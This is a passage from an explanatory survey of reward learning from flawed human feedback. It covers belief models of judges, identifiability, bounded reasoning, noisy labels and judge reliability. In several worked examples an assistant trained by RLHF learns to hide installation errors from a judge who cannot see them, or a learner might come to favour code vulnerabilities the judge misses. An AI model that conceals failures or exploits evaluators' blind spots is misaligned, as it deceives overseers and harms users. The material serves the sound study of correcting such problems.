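The learner can take the judges' beliefs into account instead of changing them. If it correctly models the judges as believing that the robot was holding the ball, it can attribute their approval to holding the ball and stop rewarding the robot for having its hand in front of the ball.

When the judge is unsure, the learner has to divide the credit. In the CUDA example, a bare log has an apparent return of −0.8, and the learner knows that the judge's suspicion is 0.3. It follows that

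0.7 × (value of stopping) + 0.3 × (value of a hidden failure) = −0.8

One equation can't determine two values. But suppose some logs clearly show that the assistant stopped, and the judge scores these at 1. The value of a hidden failure must then be (−0.8 − 0.7)/0.3 = −5. This is below the −4 for an open failure, so the learner now has a reason to show errors, although the judge has never knowingly seen a hidden failure.

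Lang and colleagues describe how to build the judge's beliefs into training. The learner starts with a guess at the rewards and computes the return of every possible history. For each observation, it averages these returns, weighted by the probability the judge gives each history after seeing that observation. It then fits the rewards to the judge's choices as usual, but with these averages in the Bradley–Terry formula. Ordinary RLHF skips the averaging, as if the judge knew the history behind each observation.

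They tested the method on the two software examples, again with a simulated judge. For each case, the table compares ordinary RLHF with a version that was given the judge's exact beliefs.

| Case | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF with the belief model | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, suspicion 0.5 | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, suspicion 0.9 | Show errors | Stop | Stop |
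| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.9 | Stop | Default log | Default log |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, trust 0.1 | Detailed log | Default log | Default log |

The belief model corrected three of the four cases. This is only a proof of concept, because the researchers wrote the judge's beliefs themselves and gave the learner the exact probability of every choice. They also attributed one of the successes, the CUDA case with a 10% chance, to luck, since the choices in that example don't fully determine the rewards.

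### What the judge's choices leave open

The remaining failure occurs because a successful CUDA install produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The judge's score therefore depends only on an average of the returns from the two kinds of success. Both have a true return of 11, but a judge who thinks them equally likely would make the same choices if a success with errors shown were worth 1 and a success with errors hidden were worth 21.

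A learner that settles on 1 and 21 will hide errors. With a 50% chance of success, it calculates the value of hiding errors as 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 and the value of showing them as 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5. It therefore selects the wrong policy even with a perfect belief model and unlimited data.

Lang and colleagues characterise exactly what the choices leave open. Let G be the list of true returns for all possible histories. Let B be a table with one row for each observation, containing the judge's probabilities for the histories. The apparent returns are then the matrix product B × G. Adding some other list G′ to the true returns makes no difference to the judge's choices if

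B × G′ = 0

They call the set of such changes the ambiguity. It includes only changes that could come from assigning a reward to each state and adding up the rewards over the history. If the set contains only zero, the judge's choices determine the true returns up to a constant, and the learner can find the best policy.

If a given history always produces the same observation and at least two histories share an observation, there are more histories than observations, so B × G′ = 0 has nonzero solutions. The learner can then recover the true returns only if none of those solutions could come from adding up rewards.

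The NumPy example meets this condition. The judge sees NumPy fail with Python installed and without it, and the difference between the two scores gives the value of having Python, and also of stopping after Python. The silent log scores 0.5 above the value of stopping, so with a trust of 0.1, the learner can conclude that a successful installation is worth 0.5/0.1 = 5 more than stopping. The CUDA example has no comparison that separates the two kinds of success.

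Noisy observations can leave an ambiguity as well. In a further example from Lang and colleagues, three situations each produce one of three signals, with these probabilities:

| Situation | Signal 1 | Signal 2 | Signal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| B | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| C | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |

Anyone who saw enough signals from the same situation could tell whether it was A, B or C. But if the judge sees one signal at a time and starts out thinking the three equally likely, the learner could add 1 to the values of A and B and subtract 2 from the value of C without changing any apparent value, because the signal probabilities for C are the average of those for A and B. If no situation's signal probabilities are a linear combination of the others', a learner can recover the true returns without knowing which signal the judge saw, provided that it knows the probabilities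 and that the judge updates correctly and rules out no situation in advance.

Where an ambiguity remains, the learner needs some other reason to prefer one set of values. It might assume that hiding errors makes no difference when there are none to hide, which gives the right answer in the CUDA example, but somebody has to supply that assumption. It might instead act cautiously and plan for the worst values that fit the judge's choices. If it knows that stopping is worth 1, it will stop after the drivers and give up the 2.5 that an open attempt would have added. Choosing arbitrarily is risky, since Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some values that fit the choices lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF does.

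### When the belief model is slightly wrong

No developer will know a judge's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the belief model causes only a small error in the inferred returns. Writing ρ for the size of the error in B, the error in the returns is at most

ρ × (size of G) × XY(12XY² + 1)

where Y measures how much B can magnify a list of returns, and X is large if B almost erases some difference between them. The expected return of every policy is then off by no more than this amount, so a policy that is best by the inferred returns can't be far from the best one.

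How reassuring this is depends on X. If X is 100 and Y is 1, the last factor is about 120,000, so the guarantee means something only for a tiny ρ. Actual errors may be much smaller than the bound, but the danger it describes is real, and the CUDA example shows why. With the value of stopping fixed at 1, a learner that has the wrong figure for the judge's suspicion will infer that

value of a hidden failure = 1 − 6 × (actual suspicion / assumed suspicion)

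If the actual suspicion is 0.30 and the learner assumes 0.29, it infers a value of −5.2 instead of −5, which hardly matters. If the actual suspicion is 0.03 and the learner assumes 0.02, it infers −8. The belief model is off by one percentage point in both cases, but in the second, the judge's score contains so little information about hidden failures that the learner has to magnify it greatly.

Assuming too much suspicion is worse for the user. The learner then infers that the judge had hidden failures in mind and didn't object to them much. If the actual suspicion is 0.3, an assumed value above 0.36 makes hidden failures look better than open ones, and the assistant goes back to hiding its errors. The average loss here is small, at 0.5, because hiding a failure is only slightly worse than showing it. With an actual suspicion of 0.03 and an assumed one of 0.3, the learner would value a hidden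 failure at 0.4, almost as highly as stopping. If the user found hidden failures disastrous, the same mistake would do much more harm.

This gives developers a reason to be careful about overestimating how much judges perceive. Ordinary RLHF is the extreme case, because it assumes the judge knows exactly what happened.

### Beliefs about features instead of whole histories

The software examples have at most eight possible histories. A real assistant can pass through far more states than anyone could list, and no judge holds a probability for each sequence of them. Lang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest modelling what people expect about the features they care about. Lang and Forré work out this idea. Their theory represents a history by the strength of each feature in it, such as how well a program works or how secure it is, and assumes that value adds up over features:

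true return = sum over features of (actual strength × value of the feature)

apparent return = sum over features of (strength the judge believes in × value of the feature)

The judge's values are the same in both lines, so if the learner knows what the judge believed, it can infer the values from the scores and apply them to the actual features.

The features also cover judges who see everything but don't understand it. A judge may read every line of a proposed mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. A model of partial views would have nothing to correct here, because the judge has the whole proof, but Lang and Forré's model allows the judge's belief about correctness to differ from the truth. Their model may not cover every kind of misjudgement. The chess judge knew which move the player had made and misjudged it through limited foresight, which is easier to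 describe as a fault in reasoning than as a false belief about what happened.

Lang and Forré use computer code to show what can go wrong. Suppose that a working program is worth 5 and a security vulnerability costs 20 (these numbers are only for illustration). The judge can tell whether a program works but never notices a vulnerability. Every working program then gets a score of 5, whatever flaws it contains. From the learner's point of view,

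5 = 5 × 1 + (value of a vulnerability) × 0

and any value for a vulnerability satisfies this equation. It could be −20, 0 or +100. A learner that happened to settle on a positive value would have a reason to add vulnerabilities to its programs, and nothing in the judge's scores would count against it.

The learner can work out the value of a vulnerability from one example in which the judge notices it. If the judge gives that program a score of −15, then 5 + (value of a vulnerability) = −15, so a vulnerability is worth −20. The learner can then apply this value to every program whose flaws the judge missed. The theory treats scores as exact, so with real judges the learner would need repeated judgements of programs with noticed vulnerabilities to average out random errors, but the judge would not need to find most of the flaws.

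The learner must also be able to identify which programs contain vulnerabilities itself, or knowing that they reduce the reward by 20 is useless. The method therefore suits systems that can assess their own work better than the judge can, and these are also the systems for which ordinary feedback is least reliable.

Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the judge's scores, together with the beliefs behind them, determine the return of every possible history. This holds if the judge's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. It isn't enough for the judge to have a belief about each feature. For example, a judge might think that a program is secure exactly when its code is neat, and score programs that look neat 10 and the others 0. Those scores fit equally well whether the judge cares only about security, only about neatness,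 or about some mixture of the two. The difference starts to matter when the agent can write neat code that isn't secure.

This suggests that developers should collect programs with a flaw the judge can see, or with messy but obviously secure code. Adding a thousand more programs with vulnerabilities that the judge overlooks would not help, but a few of these could resolve the ambiguity. Lang and Forré's framework lets developers choose such informative examples deliberately, including invented situations and cases simple enough for the judge to evaluate correctly. Developers can use these examples to correct judgements of harder cases only if the judge's values are the same in both.

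### Taking the beliefs from a large AI model

Nobody has a list of the features that a judge cares about, so nobody can specify an exact belief model, even in this simpler form. Lang and Forré therefore require only that the learner's model "covers" the true one, meaning that it can represent every set of returns and scores that the true model allows. If a covering model is also complete, the learner can use it in place of the true model and still recover the right values.

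They prove that a model covers the judge's if a single linear formula converts both the model's features into the judge's features and the model's version of the judge's beliefs into the real ones. Suppose the judge thinks only in terms of "security problems", while the learner's model has separate features for exposed passwords, missing checks on user input and outdated components. If the judge's feature is a weighted sum of these three, and the model correctly predicts what the judge believes about that sum, the learner doesn't need to know that the judge thinks in broader terms. A longer list of features makes it easier to cover the judge's, but the learner then has more values to determine and needs more varied judgements to make the model complete.

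Large AI models might supply such a list. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that linearly translate a language model's internal activity into features people can interpret. Lang and Forré take this as a hint that the features people think in may be linear combinations of what a large model already represents. They propose adapting such a model so that its internal representations mimic what a human judge believes after seeing an observation. Developers could fit a reward to the judge's scores using these imitated beliefs, then apply that reward to the model's representation of what really happened.

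The proposal is preliminary, and Lang and Forré leave testing it to future work. The software experiments by Lang and colleagues don't test it, because the learner received the judge's beliefs directly, and obtaining those beliefs is the difficult part.

One risk is that a large model that easily spots a vulnerability will represent it even when imitating a judge who missed it. If that judge gives the program its usual 5, the learner will infer from 5 = 5 + (value of a vulnerability) that the judge doesn't mind vulnerabilities. This is the same mistake as overestimating the judge's suspicion in the CUDA example. Developers could check for this by asking judges what they believe about a sample of programs and comparing their answers with the imitation. However, people can't always say what they believe, and a judge who is asked about vulnerabilities may start looking for them.

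Judges' beliefs about an agent's abilities may also matter. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* proposes a model in which these beliefs affect which behaviour people prefer, and examines which beliefs would be best for training. In the chess position, for example, two judges might see the same board and both want the player to win, yet score the queen sacrifice differently because only one expects the player to carry out the attack. A learner that modelled only what each judge thought had happened on the board could not account for the difference.

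## Modelling how the judge reasons

The chess judge saw the whole board and still misjudged the sacrifice. To correct such an error, the learner needs a model of how the judge gets from the position to a verdict.

Suppose a judge wants either to win or to keep the queen, and the learner initially considers these equally likely. The learner shows the judge two queen sacrifices that each force checkmate six moves later, and the judge rejects both.

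One learner assumes that the judge has perfect foresight. It expects a judge who wants to win to reject such a sacrifice only 10% of the time, by mistake, and a judge who wants to keep the queen to reject it 90% of the time. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the starting probability of each aim by the probability of the two rejections under that aim, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

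P(keep the queen) = 0.5 × 0.9² / (0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.1²) = 98.8%

A second learner knows that the judge looks only two moves ahead. Such a judge sees that the sacrifice loses the queen but doesn't see the checkmate, and so rejects it 90% of the time whatever the judge's aim. The two rejections are therefore equally likely under both aims, so the second learner still gives each aim a 50% probability.

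The judge then accepts a sacrifice that forces checkmate on the next move. Both learners expect a judge who wants to win to accept such a sacrifice 90% of the time, and one who wants to keep the queen to accept it 10% of the time.

| Probability that the judge wants to win | Learner that assumes perfect foresight | Learner that assumes two moves of foresight |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 50% |
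| After two rejected sacrifices with mate in six | 1.2% | 50% |
| After one accepted sacrifice with mate in one | 10% | 90% |

The second learner is now 90% sure of the right aim, while the first is still 90% sure of the wrong one. More verdicts may not help the first learner. Each rejection multiplies its odds on the wrong aim by nine, and each acceptance divides them by nine. If most of the sacrifices it shows the judge are deep ones, it becomes increasingly certain that the judge wants to keep the queen.

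An agent that has learned the right aim can use its own deeper search to find the mate in six and play the move the judge rejected.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives a shopping example of the same mistake. A customer cannot properly evaluate the cheaper of two products and buys the one in flashy packaging. A robot that doesn't account for this learns that the customer values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the customer's choice to be the worst possible one under the true reward, and so infers the opposite of what the customer wants.

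### Short foresight is different from noise

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the chance of a mistake depends only on beta and the difference in true value between the options. In chess, a sacrifice that forces mate in one and a sacrifice that forces mate in six both guarantee a win, so the formula predicts that a judge who wants to win will accept them equally often. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes the related point that people would have to estimate the value of every action perfectly to follow the standard noisy model of action exactly.

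Assuming a noisier judge makes the first learner less confident in the wrong aim but doesn't correct its mistake. If the learner had used probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 instead of 0.1 and 0.9, it would still be 70% sure of the wrong aim after all three verdicts. Xing's extended formula could represent the judge better, with a beta near zero for deep sacrifices and a default tendency against giving up the queen. But somebody would have to know which sacrifices are deep for this judge.

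In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) replace the noise with a limit on how long a person searches, and infer that limit along with the person's aim. This takes little extra computation, because a 20-step search includes every shorter search.

They first tested the method on simulated agents looking for the best of five exits from a maze. The agents planned 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these limits almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions, against 20% for a model that varied only the noise. The test favoured the method because the agents planned in exactly the way it assumed.

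The team then applied the method to about 75,000 moves from human chess games with known player ratings and time limits. The method inferred more search for stronger players, for games against stronger opponents and for games with more thinking time, which suggests that it measures something real. It was only slightly better at predicting moves than the alternatives, getting 44.2% right, compared with 43.8% for a method that adjusted a different search setting to the player's rating and 42.1% for a program that imitated people without searching. Jacob and colleagues assumed that the players wanted to win, so this experiment doesn't show that the method can discover what players want.

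A learner that doesn't know how much a judge can evaluate may have to find out by showing the judge options that are too hard. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study AI assistants that suggest changes, such as edits to a program, which the user accepts or rejects. In their model,

log odds of acceptance = κ × (gain in value − ρ × burden of evaluation)

where κ works like beta, the burden grows with the size of the change, and ρ says how much that burden deters this user. A rejection can therefore mean that the change is bad or that it is too large to check.

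The best proposals for learning about ρ are ones the user will probably reject. If the change is tiny, the user's answer hardly depends on ρ, and if it is enormous, the user will almost certainly reject it. In one of their examples, the gain equals the size of the change, the burden is its square, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The user is equally likely to accept or reject a change of size 2, but the answer is most informative at a size of about 3, where the user accepts 18% of the time.

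Zhu and colleagues simulated users who found proposals hard to evaluate. An assistant that planned for what it would learn from each answer brought 51.5% of them to their preferred outcome, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that drew the same inferences about the user but chose each proposal only for its immediate prospects. Planning ahead gave no advantage when evaluation was easier. No real users took part, and the size of a change is only a rough guide to how hard the change is to check.

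### Temptation and mistaken plans

People also make choices that they would not endorse on reflection. Someone who smokes every day may wish to quit, so a learner could predict each cigarette correctly and still get the smoker's values wrong. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that uses Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time from the same actions.

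Inconsistency can be modelled as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of something d steps in the future by 1 + kd, where k is the strength of the discount. If k is 1 and a step is a day, $100 today is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55. But $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44. A person who discounts this way plans a month ahead to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the day comes.

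In their main example, Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A doughnut is worth 10 when she eats it and −6 a step later, so 4 in total. The café meal is worth 3 and then 5, so 8 in total. The café is two steps further away than the shop, and k is 1.

| Alice's position | Discounted value of the doughnut | Discounted value of the meal |
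|---|---|---|
| Ten steps from the shop | 10/11 − 6/12 = 0.41 | 3/13 + 5/14 = 0.59 |
| One step from the shop | 10/2 − 6/3 = 3.00 | 3/4 + 5/5 = 1.75 |

Alice prefers the café when she sets out and the doughnut when she reaches the shop. Her route is a clue to this change, because another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Thumbs-up ratings that users give before acting on an answer may have a similar weakness.

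Evans and colleagues gave the program three trips by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the café. The program put the probability that this person prefers the café at 59%, whereas a version that did not allow for inconsistency over time concluded that the person prefers doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error is 7 points, so opinion may have been evenly split, but that is still far from the preference for doughnuts that counting the choices would suggest.

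Two other experiments asked people to explain single trips. When 120 participants knew that the walker was familiar with the area and had gone straight to the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. With less background, participants more often suggested a false belief or a simple preference. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or Beth might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program gave the highest scores to the same three kinds of explanation as people did.

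These comparisons test whether the program infers motives as people do. They can't show that it infers the right motive, because the walkers were fictional and people's guesses were the standard. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard.

### When a known error helps the learner

Errors of reasoning can even make a person's aims easier to infer. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people who each had one fault, such as planning only a few steps ahead, being too optimistic, or overestimating their control over chance events. A learner then tried to infer each person's reward from their actions, using either a correct model of the fault or the usual assumption of random noise.

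With the correct model, every fault except a distorted sense of gains and losses could, at the right strength, be more informative than perfect rationality. In one test, a simulated driver merged into traffic with one of four possible sets of aims, such as caring more or less about speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the aims, so the learner gained almost no information about them. A driver who planned three steps ahead merged normally with most aims but left the road to overtake when speed mattered a lot. After observing this driver, the learner gave the true aims an average probability of about 50% (a geometric mean), up from 25% at the start.

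A fault in the judge's reasoning makes their aims easier to infer if it makes their behaviour depend more on those aims, and harder to infer if it makes different aims lead to similar behaviour. In the chess example, short foresight makes inference harder when the judge considers deep sacrifices, because the judge rejects them under either aim.

When the learner wrongly treated a systematic fault as random noise, its conclusions could be worse than its starting guess, so it would have done better to ignore the person's behaviour. In one case, a person walks to a nearby reward because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider a distant one. The learner takes this as evidence that the distant reward isn't worth much more than the nearby one.

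Knowing only the type of fault was often enough to avoid this. A learner that knew a person was short-sighted, but assumed the wrong degree, usually did better than one that assumed noise. It also did better if it assumed the person steeply discounted later rewards when they really looked a fixed number of steps ahead, or the other way round. But the learner needed a precise model of the fault to learn more from a faulty person than from a perfectly rational one. Chan and colleagues tested this on simulated people, mostly in very small environments, and gave each person a single fault, whereas a real judge probably has several.

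Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask how much harm a slightly wrong model can do. In the worst case, an arbitrarily small mismatch can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. Their proof constructs a person who is biased at exactly the actions in the learner's data, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that

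expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence between the actual and assumed behaviour

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person meets. The constant c is larger if the probability of an action changes more sharply with the reward. The condition is roughly that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. When the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the largest possible error. Some simple navigation problems break the condition.

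Hong and colleagues also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumes they are experts will therefore misjudge where the pad is. As the researchers made the learner's model of the pilot more like the real players, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved. In this test, a single program trained to imitate all ten people stood in for the real players, so the result is little evidence of how individuals differ.

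*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) reports similar robustness for a method that infers goals from plans that may fail. The method worked well on human data, although nobody knew exactly how those people planned. But it chose from a short list of possible goals, as the learner in the chess example does, and a judge's real aim may not be on any such list.

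### A judge who misunderstands the task

A judge may also reason well from a mistaken understanding of how the task works. Researchers had long assumed that such misunderstandings affect feedback. In 2026, Shaheen, West and Zhang tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 people, mostly students at Arizona State University (*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*).

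Participants helped an elf called Elfie plan a route to a cookie across a grid with cliffs. Half saw grass and half saw ice. The researchers then told a random half of each group that the ground was stable and cliff edges were safe, and told the rest that the tiles were slippery and sloped towards the cliffs. Everyone had the same goal. Participants never saw Elfie walk, so they couldn't learn from experience whether she would slip.

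Each participant rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route along the edge, then gave three kinds of feedback. They chose between two routes, corrected a route by dragging points on it, and placed obstacles that stopped Elfie and made her plan again. For each kind, the researchers measured how close the resulting routes were to the best routes for slippery ground and for stable ground.

| | Grass | Ice |
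|---|---|---|
| Effect of the instructions on perceived risk | 1.33 | 0.92 |
| Effect of perceived risk on feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Effect of the instructions on feedback through perceived risk | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| Remaining effect of the instructions on feedback | 0.48 | 0.66 |

The figures are in standard deviations, except those for perceived risk, which give the change in feedback per standard deviation of risk. The instructions shifted feedback by about one standard deviation in total. Perceived risk accounted for just over half of that shift on grass and about a third on ice. The effects did not differ detectably between the three kinds of feedback, so asking for corrections instead of comparisons would probably not solve the problem.

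The remaining effect may have arisen because a single question about slipping didn't capture everything participants believed, or because some of them did what the instructions seemed to ask for. The researchers randomised the instructions but not perceived risk, so the total effect is more certain than the share that came through perceived risk. The instructions were also blunt, so everyday misunderstandings may have smaller effects.

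The rewards that Shaheen and colleagues used to compute the best routes show what could go wrong, although they did not train an agent on this feedback. The penalty was 1 for each step and 100 for a fall, and on slippery ground a tile beside a hole carried a one-in-three chance of slipping in. Someone who believes the ground is slippery therefore expects to lose about 33 on each such tile, and will add ten steps to avoid one. If the ground is stable, a learner that assumes everyone knows this has to explain the detour as a preference for longer routes or a dislike of edges. It may then keep taking detours on ground that the same person would consider safe.

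### What the judge expects of the agent

A judge can also understand the task perfectly but be wrong about how well the agent will perform it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one far from the edge. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly. But if the trained car will sometimes swerve, a judge who prefers the short road is teaching it to take a route where it could go off the cliff.

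It is therefore often better for the judge not to assume that the agent will act perfectly. The researchers define the ideal belief as the one that would lead the judge to give preferences that train the best policy, given the comparisons available and the agent's limits. They prove that, for error-free comparisons of single steps, if the judge's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With a γ of 0.9, an error of 1 could cause a loss of up to 10.

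They also trained simulated agents to cross a grid with a cliff. Each agent made a fixed share of its moves at random, to represent any limit on its ability. A simulated judge compared routes using the share it assumed was random, which could be wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Agent's actual share of random moves | Judge assumes 0% | Judge assumes 10% | Judge assumes 30% | Judge assumes 50% |
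|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.49 | 1.71 | 3.47 |
| 10% | 3.11 | 1.47 | −0.88 | −0.32 |
| 30% | −4.07 | −4.92 | −3.70 | −4.14 |
| 50% | −8.45 | −10.91 | −8.18 | −7.36 |

An accurate judge gave the best result in three of the four rows. The exception was the 10% row, where a judge who assumed perfection did better. Underestimating a perfect agent worsened the result much more than overestimating a clumsy one, at least in this grid.

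To find out whether real judges take ability into account, the researchers divided people into three groups. One group watched a video of a self-driving car driving well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. All three then compared 15 pairs of clips. The car drove legally in both clips of each pair, but faster and with less room for error in one. People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis covered 46 people per group, out of 259 recruited in total, and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence.

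In chess, the judge may give the queen sacrifice a low score because of the same kind of doubt about the agent. If so, the score becomes outdated as the agent improves.

### Separating the aim from what the judge expects next

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a judge model that covers several of these errors without naming them. It assumes that a judge who compares clips of behaviour scores each one as

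sum of the rewards in the clip + what the judge expects to follow

The learner fits both the judge's aims and the judge's expectations to the judge's choices. The expectations can be wrong for any reason, including short foresight, a false picture of the task or a low opinion of the agent. The agent trains on the aims alone. In their chess example, a judge who often prefers clips in which a player captures the queen may value the capture only because it seems to lead to a win. The learner can attribute this preference to the judge's expectations and still infer that the judge's only aim is to win.

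Knox and colleagues' regret model, which compares each action with the best one, recovers the right aim only if the judge knows which action is best.

Marklund and Van Roy tested their model with two simulated judges who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One judge understood the grid, but the other thought the robot could walk through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so overvalued the other corners. The judges made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from each. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of very short clips to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the range of rewards, which is a lot for 25 squares. Comparing clips that end in the same place speeds up learning, because the judge's expectations are then the same for both clips and cancel.

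The method has to assume that the judge's expectations depend only on where a clip ends. It wouldn't correct the feedback on Elfie's routes, because participants were judging plans and feared a slip along the way rather than after the end. In chess, the only reward comes when the game is over, so some clips would have to include the end of a game. Otherwise, the judge's expectations alone could explain all the choices, and the learner could infer nothing about the aim.

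## Weighting each judgement by its reliability

A learner rarely has a detailed model of how a judge reasons. A simpler remedy is to estimate how reliable each judgement is and give the doubtful ones less weight, which does not require knowing why the judge errs.

### Correcting for a known rate of flips

Suppose that a share f of all labels come out reversed, for example because judges sometimes press the wrong button. If p is the chance that a judge would choose A without such slips, then

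observed chance of A = (1 − f)p + f(1 − p)

With p at 0.9 and f at 0.2, the observed chance is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A learner that knows f can solve the equation for p:

p = (observed chance − f) / (1 − 2f)

Here that gives (0.74 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.9, and the learned reward gap goes from 1.05 back up to 2.20. (The 2017 allowance for random answers is the same formula with f at 5%.)

If f is 0.5, the observed chance is 0.5 whatever p is, and the correction divides by zero. The correction is already sensitive to random error at lower values of f. If f is 0.45 and p is 0.9, the observed chance is 0.54 and the correction divides by 0.1, so a random error of two points in the observed chance shifts the estimate of p by 20 points. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a guarantee that requires 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels as clean data would. That is about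 2.8 times as many if f is 0.2, 25 times if it is 0.4 and 100 times if it is 0.45.

They build the correction into the training penalty:

corrected penalty = [(1 − f) × penalty for the label − f × penalty for the opposite label] / (1 − 2f)

With f at 0.4, this is three times the first penalty minus twice the second. A flipped label now pushes the model harder in the wrong direction than in ordinary training, but correct labels outnumber flipped ones, and on average the penalty equals the one from clean labels. In one test, the researchers flipped 40% of the labels in a set of 10,000 comparisons, then used the set to train a language model to write positive film reviews. A separate program scored how positive the reviews were. Ordinary direct preference optimisation averaged 0.88, while the corrected version averaged 0.99, the same as training on clean labels.

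With real judges, nobody knows f. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a setting to tune and considers only values below 0.5. This restriction is necessary because a p of 0.9 with an f of 0.2 and a p of 0.1 with an f of 0.8 both give an observed chance of 0.74. The learner can't tell from the labels whether judges are usually right or usually wrong, so it has to assume they are usually right.

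In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a reward model picked the best of 20 summaries, and GPT-5 compared its pick with the language model's default summary. After the team flipped 40% of the labels, GPT-5 preferred a standard reward model's pick 69.1% of the time and a corrected model's pick 77.5% of the time. Without added flips, the figures were 79.4% and 82.8%. They also prove that setting f, the assumed flip rate, too high does no harm, but the proof assumes that judges would all choose the same answer if there were no flips. If the true preference is 90% and the learner sets f to 0.3 when it is really 0.2, the formula gives a p of 1.1, so the learner treats a strong preference as a certainty.

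If every judgement has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, the errors don't change which option the majority prefers, so correcting for them mostly restores the size of the gaps between options. When some judgements are more reliable than others, weighting them by estimated reliability can change the ranking.

### Estimating each judge's reliability

Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time, two others are right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first judge picks A and the other two pick B. If either answer was equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds in favour of A are

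(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4

so A is the better answer with a probability of 80%, although a majority vote would choose B.

The learner can estimate these accuracies if several judges label the same pairs. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, start with a guess at which answers are better and count how often each judge agrees with it. They use the counts to improve the guess, and repeat both steps until the estimates stop changing. They estimate how often each judge reports A, B or a tie when the truth is A, B or a tie, which shows which judges often avoid choosing. Pairs on which reliable judges agree then count for more in training. The discount is mild, since a pair that splits the judges evenly still gets a weight of one half, while a unanimous pair gets at most 1.

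*RE-PO* (2025) applied a similar procedure to 227 real judges. Most of their estimated reliabilities were close to 1, but a minority were much lower, even when the procedure started by assuming that judges are right 95% or 99% of the time.

A low reliability estimate only means that a judge disagrees with the other judges and with the model trained on their labels, so an expert who notices errors that everyone else misses would also get a low estimate. The crowdworkers who overlooked false statements in confident answers agreed with each other fairly well, so this procedure would probably have rated them as reliable.

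*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring judges on their own consistency instead, such as whether they give the same answer when someone asks again later or rewords the question. This doesn't penalise an expert who disagrees with the other judges, but a judge who always prefers the tidier answer would also score well.

### Choosing which judge to ask

If the judges' reliability is known, the learner can also choose which of them to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that is given every judge's beta and keeps a probability for each possible reward. Before each question, it calculates which judge's answer would improve its estimate most on average, and asks that judge.

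A less reliable judge is often more informative. Suppose the learner already knows that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 2. A reliable judge with a beta of 10 picks A more than 99% of the time in both cases, so its answer reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. A less reliable judge with a beta of 1 picks A 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 88% of the time if it is 2. Over a few dozen questions, the number of mistakes shows how large the gap is. An agent needs to know this to weigh a small chance of a very good outcome against a safe but modest one.

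Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 judges, with betas from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. Across 100 questions, a learner that chose which judge to ask learned the reward more accurately than one that always asked the most reliable judge or one that asked judges at random. It first asked reliable judges, to learn which features were good or bad, and then asked less reliable ones, to learn how much each feature mattered.

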